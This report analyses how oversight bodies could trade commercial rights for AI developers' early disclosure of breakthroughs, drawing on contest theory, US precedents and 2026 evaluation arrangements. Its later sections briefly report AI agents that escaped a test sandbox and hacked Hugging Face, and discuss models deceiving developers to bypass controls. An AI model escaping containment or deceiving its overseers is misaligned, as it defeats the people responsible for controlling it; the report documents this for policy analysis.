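With more contestants, the sponsor may do best to stay silent until a certain number have succeeded. Suppose a month's work costs a contestant 3 and would earn 10 on average if the contestant knew the innovation was possible and could keep the whole prize. The sponsor should announce the third success, because a month's work would be worth 3.3 with three people sharing the prize but only 2.5 with four. If the work would earn less than 6 instead of 10, the sponsor should announce the first success and give that contestant the whole prize. This rule is optimal among contests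 that never pay a later success more than an earlier one.

Marina Halac told Columbia Business School that hiding results and sharing the prize is ideal when success is unlikely. This advice fits projects that may well be impossible. If the innovation is probably possible but each attempt is unlikely to succeed, the public contest can be better, as in the top row.

Deck and Kimbrough tested the theory with 56 participants at a laboratory in Alaska, who drew chips from a bag to represent research attempts. At a 75% success rate, participants were about 60 percentage points more likely to try again after a failure when results were hidden and the prize was shared than in the public winner-takes-all contest. At a 25% success rate, the two designs did about equally well, although the theory predicts that the public contest would do better. Hiding results also helped in the winner-takes-all contest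 at the 75% rate, which contradicts the theory. The experiment suggests that news of failure discourages people, though drawing another chip is a much smaller decision than funding another year of research.

These contests reveal who has succeeded, but a sponsor could also reveal the solutions. Boudreau and Lakhani tested this in a field experiment with programmers working on a computational biology problem. Some could see one another's solutions during the contest, while others saw them only at the end. Early disclosure weakened the incentive to work but let participants build on the best solutions so far. It also narrowed the search, because people improved existing approaches instead of trying new ones.

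### What this means for confidential reports

An oversight team that keeps reports confidential is running something like a hidden contest. If it also gives exclusivity only to the first developer to report an advance, the combination does worst in both rows of the table. Developers who think a rival has already claimed the right have little reason to report.

In the earlier example, the narrow-lead developer needed $4 million on top of exclusivity, or $22 million with no protection. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that a rival has already reported the same method, it needs $14.8 million on average. If the team instead gives later reporters half the protection, their risk of losing the market falls from 30% to 20%. A developer that knows it is late then needs $13 million, and one that is 60% sure needs $9.4 million on average.

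Sharing the right is more useful to the team than to the sponsor in the model, because the sponsor has no use for a second success, while the team wants to know about every laboratory that has a dangerous method. The main drawback is delay, since a developer has less reason to hurry if it can still get half the right after a rival reports. To limit the delay, the team could share the right only among developers that report within, say, three months of the first report. It would have to keep the deadline secret until it passed, because announcing it would reveal that someone had made the breakthrough.

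Halac and colleagues find that, under the sharing rule, contestants who can't improve a success have no reason to delay reporting it to the sponsor. AI developers can usually improve an advance, so the team would still need to cover later improvements.

The team should be more reluctant than a prize sponsor to announce a success. In the model, contestants care only about the prize, so news that someone has won can lead the others to stop working. AI laboratories can also profit from using a method, so the same news would encourage them to look for it.

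### Can a prize slow a race?

A prize for a breakthrough normally makes a race more intense. In the earlier race for 100, a safety shortcut was worth 10 to a developer. If a sponsor adds a prize of 50 for finishing first, the same shortcut is worth 15.

Naudé and Dimitri (2020), in *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams take part. A prize for an intermediate result makes it more likely that someone will reach the final goal, and Naudé and Dimitri think this makes public control more urgent. Suppose a project costs 60 and has a one-in-ten chance of earning 500. It isn't worth starting, because the expected income is only 50. If the team also has an even chance of winning an intermediate prize of 40, its expected income rises to 70, so it enters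 the race.

Their remedy is to tax AI and use government procurement. The tax makes winning less profitable, and procurement can encourage teams to cooperate. A voluntary prize can't reduce the winner's gain, because a developer that would earn more without the prize declines it. Prizes can still help if they reward something other than speed. An oversight team could offer them for better safeguards or ways to detect hidden training runs. It knows roughly what it wants in these areas, and publishing the results would often be useful.

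Paying for a report affects a race less than paying for an advance if the payment only covers the cost of reporting. With exclusivity and a payment of 4, the narrow-lead developer earns no more from its research than it would have in secret, so the scheme gives it no new reason to do more research. If the team pays everyone enough to attract leaders, the narrow-lead developer's surplus of 16.8 works like a prize for making the advance.

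Even the smaller reward affects the race, because exclusivity makes finishing second less attractive. A team mainly worried about racing should therefore prefer cash or a licence to deploy, and offer the same reward for a report whether the developer was first or third. It also shouldn't offer more for more dangerous advances unless developers would otherwise hide them.

The table compares the bargain with the alternatives.

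| | Secrecy | Patent | Prize | Buyout | Rights-for-disclosure bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | Customers | Customers, through monopoly prices | The sponsor | Taxpayers, less the income from random sales | Customers for exclusivity; taxpayers for cash |
| **Who learns** | Nobody outside, unless the secret leaks | Anyone who reads the patent | The judges, and the public if the rules require it | Bidders and the public | The oversight team |
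| **When** | After a leak or a rival's own discovery | Usually 18 months after the application | When someone claims the prize, or at the end of the contest | When the office publishes the patent, before the auction | Before deployment, sale or publication |
| **What someone must verify** | Nothing | That the invention is new and the description is adequate | That the entry meets the target | The private value, and that bidders haven't colluded | That the advance works, how dangerous it is and whether the developer has left anything out |
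| **Effect on racing** | Rewards a lead and hides its size | Rewards filing first | Adds to the gain from winning | Adds even more if the markup is large | Small if payments only cover the cost of reporting; larger with exclusivity |
| **Who responds** | Leaders and determined actors | Developers with modest advances or products that are easy to inspect | Anyone who thinks they can reach the target | Inventors with valuable patents that courts will enforce | Profit-seekers with narrow leads, and leaders that need a licence |

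## What happened when governments traded rights for disclosure?

Under several arrangements in US law, whoever tells an official body about an invention or product gains or keeps some rights. Four of these are close enough to a rights-for-disclosure bargain to serve as evidence. They cover federally funded research, atomic energy, inventions with military uses, and medicines for children. In each case, it is hard to tell whether the right produced any disclosure that would not have happened without it.

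### Keeping title to federally funded inventions

Until 1980, the US government generally owned any invention that a university or company made with federal research money. The Bayh-Dole Act of that year, in its section on the *Disposition of rights*, lets a small business or nonprofit organization keep ownership, or "elect to retain title," if it reports the invention to the agency that paid for the work. An agency can write a different rule into the contract in some cases, such as when a foreign government controls the recipient.

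The timetable, according to GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, is as follows:

1. The inventor tells the university or company about the invention.
2. The university or company has two months to disclose it to the agency.
3. It then has up to two years to decide whether to keep title, or less if the invention has become public.
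4. If it keeps title, it normally has to apply for a patent within a year.
5. Once it has the patent, it tries to bring the invention to market and reports regularly on its progress.

If the recipient misses the deadline for disclosing the invention, choosing whether to keep ownership or applying for a patent, the government can take ownership. Even if the recipient meets every deadline, the government gets a free and irrevocable licence to use the invention for its own purposes. It can also make the owner license the invention to others, for instance if the owner fails to put it to practical use, though no agency had used this power by 2012.

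This has the same structure as the bargain, and it needs no separate fine because the penalty for silence is losing the right. The deadline is weak, though, because the two months start only when the inventor tells the employer, and the agency can't observe that.

The main difference is that grant recipients agree to report inventions before they have any. A university that takes a grant doesn't yet know whether the research will produce something worth hiding. By the time it knows, staying silent would break a contract, so silence is a much worse option for it than for a laboratory working with its own money. Another difference is that the agency mostly wants to get inventions to market and to avoid paying for ones it can use free of charge, and isn't checking for danger.

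Recipients disclosed about 50,000 inventions to 30 agencies in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. They kept title to 56%, declined it for 21% and were still deciding on 18%. The rest were research tools or biological materials that they didn't patent. Low commercial potential was the reason in 72% of the cases where recipients declined title. Small companies declined title to 8% of their inventions, and large companies to 28%.

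Recipients therefore reported about 10,000 inventions they turned out not to want. Their contracts required the reports, but the order of the steps probably helped too, because reporting an invention preserved the option to take title to it before anyone knew its value. Suppose a report costs $2,000 to prepare and there is a 1% chance that the invention will be worth $1 million. The option is worth $10,000 on average, so the report is worth making even though the recipient will decline title 99 times out of 100. An oversight team could copy this by taking the report first and letting the developer choose its commercial right later. The option would have to be worth more in AI, where a report brings a risk of leaks as well as paperwork.

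### How many inventions go unreported?

Nobody knows how many inventions go unreported to the agencies. Most agencies use a shared online system called iEdison, which doesn't let recipients state that a grant produced no inventions. When an agency receives no report, it therefore can't tell whether there was nothing to report or the recipient failed to report an invention. Officials told GAO that adding such "null reports" would require a major redesign and a great deal of paperwork, because most grants produce no inventions. An oversight team that asked a few dozen AI developers for quarterly reports would have far fewer empty reports to handle.

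Some omissions are innocent because researchers don't always recognize that they have made an invention they must report, especially at smaller universities that rarely work with the government. The Department of Energy asks recipients to certify that they have reported everything and also searches patent records for unreported inventions.

Older figures suggest that the omissions were substantial. In 1999 federal auditors examined 633 medical patents held by 12 academic institutions. They concluded that 143 (23%) had most likely come from research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), although the institutions had neither reported them to the system nor acknowledged the funding in the patent.

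The act requires the acknowledgement so that outsiders know the government has rights in the invention. Of academic biomedical patents issued between 1980 and 2007, 43% included it, while the government paid for about 60% of academic biomedical research. The share fell to 28% around 1991 and rose to 53% by 2006. The gap suggests that universities left out some acknowledgements, but privately funded projects might also produce more patents for the same money. Patents that universities had reported to the NIH provide a cleaner test, because all of them should have acknowledged the funding. Even in 2007, fewer than 90% did. Since the universities had told the agency about these patents, this shows only that they left out the public statement.

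Omissions also affected important inventions, including patents on approved drugs, which universities presumably track carefully. A closer look at approved drugs with academic patents found 15 patents, covering eight drugs, where the inventors' federal grants raised substantial questions about whether the patents should have been reported.

Losing title is a severe penalty, but it deters a university only if someone notices that it failed to disclose an invention. Outsiders can't search iEdison, so a competitor or a patients' group can't easily tell the agency what is missing. A confidential register of AI breakthroughs would have the same weakness, so the oversight team would have to find the missing disclosures itself.

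The act probably brings in some reports that a duty to report alone would not, because a university that wants to license an invention needs secure ownership. But these figures don't separate the effect of the right to keep title from that of the contract's reporting requirement. That would require comparing similar recipients that all had to report, only some of which could keep title.

### Atomic energy: a duty to report and a board to pay

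After the Second World War, Congress wanted to keep the methods for making atomic weapons out of hostile hands while encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy. It required inventors to report their inventions, took away some of their patent rights and offered them money instead.

*Incentives & Awards*, an appendix to a 1976 report by the Energy Research and Development Administration, describes the terms of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Anyone who made an invention for producing fissionable material or using atomic energy for military purposes had to report it to the Atomic Energy Commission, either directly or by applying for a US patent. The act revoked patents on inventions useful only for those purposes and barred new patents for weapons. If a patented invention had other uses, the owner kept the rights to those uses.

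Owners could claim compensation through a Patent Compensation Board. The 1954 act kept the board but narrowed the patent bar to inventions useful only in atomic weapons. Under *42 USC 2187*, inventors with no right to compensation or a royalty can apply for an award if they have complied with the reporting rule. The commission isn't required to grant one.

For a weapons invention, this is nearly the opposite of a rights-for-disclosure bargain, because the inventor loses the commercial right by law and must hope for a payment set by the government. At a Senate hearing in 1946, the chairman asked whether someone could make the greatest invention in the field and receive no award. Captain Lavender, who was handling the government's side of patent negotiations, replied, "If he did not want to accept the award that was offered to him."

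Few inventors made claims. By 1976 the board had docketed 38 cases and decided 29. The median case took three years and four months, and one took 18 years. Four large claims, including one over patents on a method for separating uranium isotopes, concerned billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium. The government settled all four for less than $1 million in total.

The best-documented award went to the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues. In Rome in 1934, they had found that slowing neutrons down made them much better at producing radioactive substances. They obtained a US patent on the process in 1940, and it turned out to be important for nuclear reactors. Turchetti (2006), in *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay*, follows their attempts to get paid:

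- **1946:** Their lawyer offered to sell the patent for at least $450,000.
- **1948:** They claimed $1 million plus $100,000 a year until the patent expired, or $1.9 million in all.
- **1949:** The commission's lawyer denied that the process was essential. He also argued that Fermi couldn't make a claim because he sat on one of the commission's advisory committees.
- **1950:** They asked a court for $10 million. Within a month, one of the inventors, Bruno Pontecorvo, had fled to the Soviet Union, which badly weakened the others' bargaining position.
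- **1953:** The commission paid $300,000, or about $28,000 for each inventor after tax.

The inventors' claim was harder to argue because secrecy kept them from questioning witnesses about classified methods. The government was already using the process and could set its own price, so this was an extreme case of the commitment problem an oversight team faces.

Turchetti says the board compensated the owners of only one other set of patents, on plutonium, and puts the total cost of acquiring the claimed patents at $700,000. This account doesn't match the four settlements in *Incentives & Awards*, though the two may cover different things. Both imply that the government paid very little for patents that had been central to its nuclear programme.

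The government learned nothing new by paying Fermi's group. The inventors had described their work in leading journals in the 1930s, and the patent had been public since 1940. According to Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953), the money compensated them for losing part of the patent and for the government's use of the process. Prompt and generous payments might still have encouraged other inventors to come forward, but this one came 18 years after the original patent application.

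The commission never really used the Patent Compensation Board as an incentive. *Incentives & Awards* calls the board more of a substitute court and says the commission rewarded people mainly through two scientific awards, named after Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. NASA's Inventions and Contributions Board was closer to a reward scheme. It could pay up to $100,000 for an invention without asking Congress, and the inventor then gave up any other claim for compensation. The Patent Compensation Board still exists, and eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, places it in the Department of Energy.

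The small number of claims gives little reason to think that the prospect of payment led many inventors to report. It doesn't prove that inventors ignored the duty to report, because they could report without asking for money.

### Secrecy orders: losing the right after disclosing

Since 1940, the US patent office has been able to order that an invention in a patent application be kept secret, and to suspend the application. These orders show how developers respond when an official body takes their information but withholds the reward.

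*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) studies the secrecy orders of the Second World War. The patent office could issue one if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". At first, inventors who broke an order risked losing their patent rights. From 1941 they also faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Inventors under an order could offer their invention to the government and seek payment for its use, but only if they eventually received a patent. They had no right of appeal.

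It was much easier to impose an order than to lift one. Staff from four agencies reviewed the applications that patent examiners had flagged, and a recommendation from any one agency was enough for an order. All four had to agree to lift an order early, and reaching agreement took two to six months. Officials tended to be cautious and leave orders in place.

The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 applications. They covered fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The office cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. By the end of that year, fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

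Gross measured the effects by combining records of nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979 with the files of three wartime agencies. These files identify 8,475 of the applications under secrecy orders, or about three-quarters of the likely total. The study leaves out Manhattan Project patents because the mass cancellation didn't apply to them.

Firms that received many orders moved their patenting away from the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting altogether for a time. The response was strongest among firms outside the government's research effort, which makes sense because they were less likely to have a government customer to replace the lost market. Large firms were less affected.

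The orders also held back later inventions. Patents kept secret for a long time received fewer citations from later patents, apparently because a generation of follow-on inventions never appeared. The chemical company Du Pont seems to have been unable to commercialize its secret inventions until the orders ended.

But secrecy did protect the technology. Gross found that new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or the wider literature until after the war.

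The shift in patenting may mean that firms stopped working on the affected technologies, or that they continued and kept the results to themselves. The second would be worse for an oversight team whose main purpose is to learn about dangerous advances. Officials discussing a peacetime version in 1945 worried that secrecy orders would lead inventors to hide their work.

Suppose a patent would be worth 100 to a firm and keeping the invention as a trade secret would be worth 80. If a secrecy order would leave the firm with nothing, it should apply for the patent only if the chance of an order is below 20%. The wartime average was about 4%, too low to deter this firm, but the chance must have been much higher in fields such as radar.

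The average today is far lower. The patent office issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. Gross, in a summary for VoxEU, puts the usual number at tens to hundreds a year. A rate that low should deter hardly anyone in general, but an AI laboratory with a dangerous advance would ask how often the government restricts advances like its own.

The laboratory would lose less than Du Pont did if it could keep using the method in its own data centre. But an order that also stopped it from selling the resulting model would remove most of that advantage.

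Congress improved the terms in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Secrecy orders now expire after a year unless an agency renews them, and inventors can appeal. An oversight team could also let its restrictions expire unless someone justifies extending them. A year is still a long time for an AI developer whose advance may lose half its earning power in that period.

### Six more months for testing drugs on children

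Doctors often give children medicines that companies have tested only on adults. Historically, about 20% of the drugs that US doctors prescribed for children had gone through testing in children and won approval for that use, according to *How young can children reliably and validly self-report their health-related quality of life?*

In 1997 Congress offered drug companies a reward for studying their drugs in children. According to *Perspectives on the Efficacy of Antidepressants for Child and Adolescent Depression*, a company that does these studies gets another six months of market exclusivity, which keeps cheaper generic versions out. The drug must still have some exclusivity when the company does the studies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, decides which studies to request. Ly and Church (2021) point out in *Examining the Impact of the BPCA* that the company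 can refuse.

This differs from the bargain because the company usually has to produce the information, whereas an AI developer already knows about its breakthrough. In another respect it is the closest of the four cases, because a private company gives a safety regulator evidence about risks in exchange for a commercial right.

The company gets the six months regardless of what the studies find, so the reward gives it no reason to hide disappointing results, such as a finding that the drug doesn't work in children.

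*Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* says that industry had done rather little research on children until the late 1990s. Between 1998 and May 2008, companies carried out more than 300 studies under the programme, which led to 148 changes in drug labels. About half of the studies tested whether a drug worked, a third looked at how the body processed it, and a fifth assessed its safety.

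Since 2003, the FDA has also been able to require studies of drugs that many children are likely to use, or that would offer them an important advantage over existing treatments, so some of the studies done since then might have happened without the reward. The years before 2003 give a better idea of what the reward could do alone, although there was no comparable group of companies without it.

### What did the six months cost?

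Customers paid a lot for this information because they had to wait longer for generic drugs. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* (Sinha and colleagues, 2018) examined 141 trials, which had a median cost of $36.4 million. The median net return was $176 million for the 48 drugs with financial data. The paper suggested that policymakers consider paying for such studies directly.

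If a company earned its extra income evenly over the six months, a little more than one month of that income would have covered the median cost. This estimate is rough because the two medians may not describe the same drug. A shorter right would also have deterred companies whose drugs sold less. The oversight team faces the same problem whenever it makes one offer to everyone.

*Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* shows how much the reward varies. It covers four drugs whose trials cost their manufacturers an average of $39 million per drug:

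| Drug | First approved | Exclusivity granted | Estimated revenue from exclusivity, $ million | Approved for use in children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 2006 | 2019 | 65 | No |
| Dasatinib | 2006 | 2018 | 389 | Yes |
| Eribulin | 2010 | 2022 | 42 | No |
| Ruxolitinib | 2011 | 2023 | 741 | No |

Eribulin's revenue barely covered the average cost of the trials, while ruxolitinib brought in 19 times as much. The difference comes from the drugs' sales, not from what doctors learned about children from the trials.

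Li and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern. According to *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*, the return was very high for the best-selling drugs, which the programme overcompensated, but could be negative for others.

Companies therefore have a reason to choose profitable drugs over the ones that children most need. Suppose the trials cost $36.4 million and the company would keep half of its revenue from the extra six months of exclusivity as profit. The trials would pay for themselves only if the drug sells for more than about $146 million a year. The company would lose money testing a drug with sales of $50 million a year, even if most of the patients are children. An old drug with no exclusivity left doesn't qualify.

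The evidence for this is indirect because the figures measure companies' returns, not medical need. They show where the incentive was strongest, but not how many badly needed studies companies declined to do.

The table also shows a long delay, with the FDA granting exclusivity 11 to 13 years after it first approved these drugs. Cancer trials in children may take a long time, but the reward also gives companies little reason to hurry. The six months come at the end of a drug's protection, so a company can wait to see how well the drug sells before it pays for trials. An oversight team could avoid this problem by starting the commercial right on the day of the report.

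### Did the right produce the disclosure?

| Case | Who discloses | What they get | Did the right add disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayh-Dole Act | Recipients of federal research money | Title to the invention | Probably some, but contracts already require reports |
| Atomic Energy Acts | Anyone who makes an invention in the field | Possible compensation or an award | Little sign of it |
| Secrecy orders | Patent applicants | No patent until the order ends | No; firms moved their patenting elsewhere |
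| Paediatric exclusivity | Drug companies that agree to do studies | Six more months of exclusivity | Very likely, though some studies later became compulsory |

Paediatric exclusivity has the strongest claim to have worked, because companies were free to refuse and hundreds of studies followed where there had been few. Unlike inventors who dealt with the Patent Compensation Board, these companies knew exactly what they would get and usually received a right worth much more than it cost to earn.

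But the FDA could ask for studies only because it knew which drugs existed. An oversight team can't request a report on a training method it has never heard of. The Bayh-Dole Act handles that problem better because it gets funding recipients to promise disclosure before they invent anything. A government could attach a similar promise to something AI developers want before their next breakthrough, such as a public contract or access to government computing power. It would then have to decide what to offer developers that need neither.

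All four arrangements apply to people and organizations that the government can identify and that have something to lose. Universities want more grants, patent applicants give their names and want patents, and drug companies need the FDA's approval for their next product. The atomic energy rules legally covered everyone, but the people who made claims were patent owners whose inventions the government already knew about. None of these cases shows how the bargain would work with a hidden developer, or with one willing to give up the benefits, as Iraq was when it pursued a bomb despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Universities that depended on federal money still failed to report nearly a quarter of the patents in the 1999 sample, and a developer with less to lose would probably report less.

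## Do AI developers now disclose to overseers under such a bargain?

At the end of 2026, the leading AI developers let outsiders examine some unreleased models, but none of the main arrangements gave a developer a commercial right in return for reporting a breakthrough early. Most of this access was voluntary. State laws required some reports, mainly about accidents. Until April, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied commercial rights to a breakthrough.

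| Arrangement | What the developer discloses | When | To whom | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Models, for tests of dangerous capabilities | Usually shortly before release | US and UK government testers | Test results and some credibility |
| Embedded evaluators | Selected models, records and conversations with staff | During training and internal use | Outside organizations that the developer has chosen | Advice and some credibility |
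| White House accord | What an auditor needs to monitor model safety | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | The auditor and a committee of the developer's board | No legal right |
| State incident laws | The date and a short summary of an incident | After the incident | A state agency | It avoids a penalty |

### Testing by governments

The US government's testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models under voluntary arrangements. A developer gets an expert opinion and can tell customers that government testers have examined its model. A developer that stops cooperating can still sell its model.

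These tests begin when a developer hands over a model, so the laboratory in the running example could use its training method for months beforehand. The testers might never learn that it existed.

CAISSI also has little to bargain with. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In the earlier example, a leading developer needed $20.8 million to report a single advance, about twice the centre's annual budget.

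Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political pressure could change the centre's findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more money. A developer deciding whether to report a secret method would want to know who else in the government might read the report.

The White House also finalized a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House still had not released it in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not tell whether developers would get anything in return.

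In October, CAISI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. One is to notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover AI agents that bypass their operators' controls, not breakthroughs.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise.

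Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. Evaluators can instead see the information and publish their conclusions. A confidential report to an oversight team would similarly let the team see sensitive information without making it public.

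METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, has more access to Anthropic than any other evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material.

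METR is in the top tier of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, and most of the others get less. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The last exclusion could matter a great deal, because a new architecture might be the breakthrough. A person familiar with earlier evaluations told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

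OpenAI's programme is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, are the most fully documented. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. They can examine a handful of models, at least one of which is only for internal use.
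- They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI approves the staff and covers computing costs, but doesn't pay Transluce.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about the model it knows least about. The full report goes to a committee of the foundation connected with the developer. Keeping the public uninformed would be acceptable in a confidential scheme if the full report went instead to someone who could act for the public.

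Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The six can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise.

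Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

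An evaluator who talks with employees can learn what the company has left out. That autumn, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be more reluctant to tell evaluators about an unreported advance.

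Embedded evaluators could still provide a check that the bargain needs, because developers decide whether to report each advance. An evaluator with access to training records might find an advance that the developer has concealed. This raises the chance of detection, but it deters concealment only if detection has consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

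### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading US technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by CNBC. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The deadlines came later. On 3 December, officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to do the following:

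- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

None of these milestones requires a company to tell the government about a new capability, and a company that did so would receive no commercial right in return.

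### What state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three laws define the term identically. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers involve actual harm, such as an injury.

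The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think the attack on Hugging Face may not have met these conditions. It wasn't clear whether the agents had deceived anyone, and the limited damage fell far short of a catastrophe. A compulsory report needs little more than a date and a brief summary.

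A new training method doesn't count as an incident. Even if California extended its law to breakthroughs, its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too low to change many decisions. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the fine would add only $200,000 to the expected cost of silence, while the developer with a narrow lead in the earlier example needed a $4 million payment to report.

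Another part of California's SB 53 comes closer to early disclosure. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena share Kolt and colleagues' worry that such duties can discourage rigorous testing. They recommend minimum standards for assessments and regular reports that don't depend on a product launch.

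They also object that some states can't freely share what they learn about internal models, even though the federal government would have to handle any serious threat to national security. But this restriction also benefits developers, because a report is less likely to leak when fewer agencies see it.

Information that a developer volunteers may also be used in a case against it. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Arnold and Llerena note that reporting is still almost entirely voluntary, and that companies that provide information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

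### Proposals that come closer to an exchange

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) suggest something much like a rights-for-disclosure bargain in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They worry that developers will increasingly keep their best models for internal use, where the models can speed up the developers' own research. They propose that companies tell selected government agencies about these models' capabilities and safeguards. In return, the government could help with energy supplies and security.

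Government help with security would reduce the loss a developer expects from reporting. The leader in the earlier example expected to lose 9.8 from leaks. If that help halved the risk of a leak, the payment the leader needed would fall from 20.8 to 15.9. Earlier access to electricity might be worth that much to a developer short of power.

But the government would have to withhold this help from developers that don't report. If every large data centre gets a fast grid connection anyway, a developer gains nothing by reporting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same weakness while states could buy reactors without joining.

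Extra electricity could also speed up the race, because a developer that reports one dangerous advance and receives enough power for a much larger training run may reach the next one sooner. Help with security doesn't have this drawback, and it makes theft by a hostile state less likely.

A more radical idea, internal model transparency, would require a laboratory that starts using a model for its own work to let researchers at rival laboratories use it too. Suppose one laboratory's internal model makes its research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a rival's makes its research 1.2 times as fast. The first laboratory then works 25% faster than its rival. With sharing, both would work at 1.5 times the no-AI speed, so neither would gain an advantage over the other by building a better research assistant. Each would then have less reason to hurry towards AI that automates AI research.

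Each laboratory receives access to the others' models in exchange for its own. For the leader, this is a bad trade, because it gives up its advantage and gets a tool worse than the one it has. A law would therefore have to compel it. The policy also has practical problems:

- A laboratory could give its rivals a weakened version of the model or charge them an absurd price.
- Laggards would speed up at first, which could make a later slowdown harder to arrange because more laboratories would be near the front.
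- Laboratories would still want better coding models because customers pay for them.

The laboratory in the running example would have to share the model it built but not its training method. Rivals and any evaluators with access could test what the model can do, but they might not discover how cheaply others could build a similar one.

### Why would anyone report to a clearing house?

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a clearing house in which a US government coordinator would receive reports from developers and independent researchers and pass the important ones to agencies that could prepare a defence. In one hypothetical case, researchers improve a freely available biological design tool and find that it makes pathogens easier to design. Governments then have time to follow developments and work on countermeasures.

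The proposal lists the disincentives to reporting as a gap in the present system and relies partly on stronger legal duties to overcome them. It doesn't offer developers a commercial right in exchange for reporting. When the proposal appeared in 2024, an executive order by President Biden already required some developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

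A duty to report also depends on a clear definition of what counts as reportable. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that if the definition is vague, companies afraid of liability for silence might overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports, while others might withhold a report if they weren't sure the law would protect them for making it.

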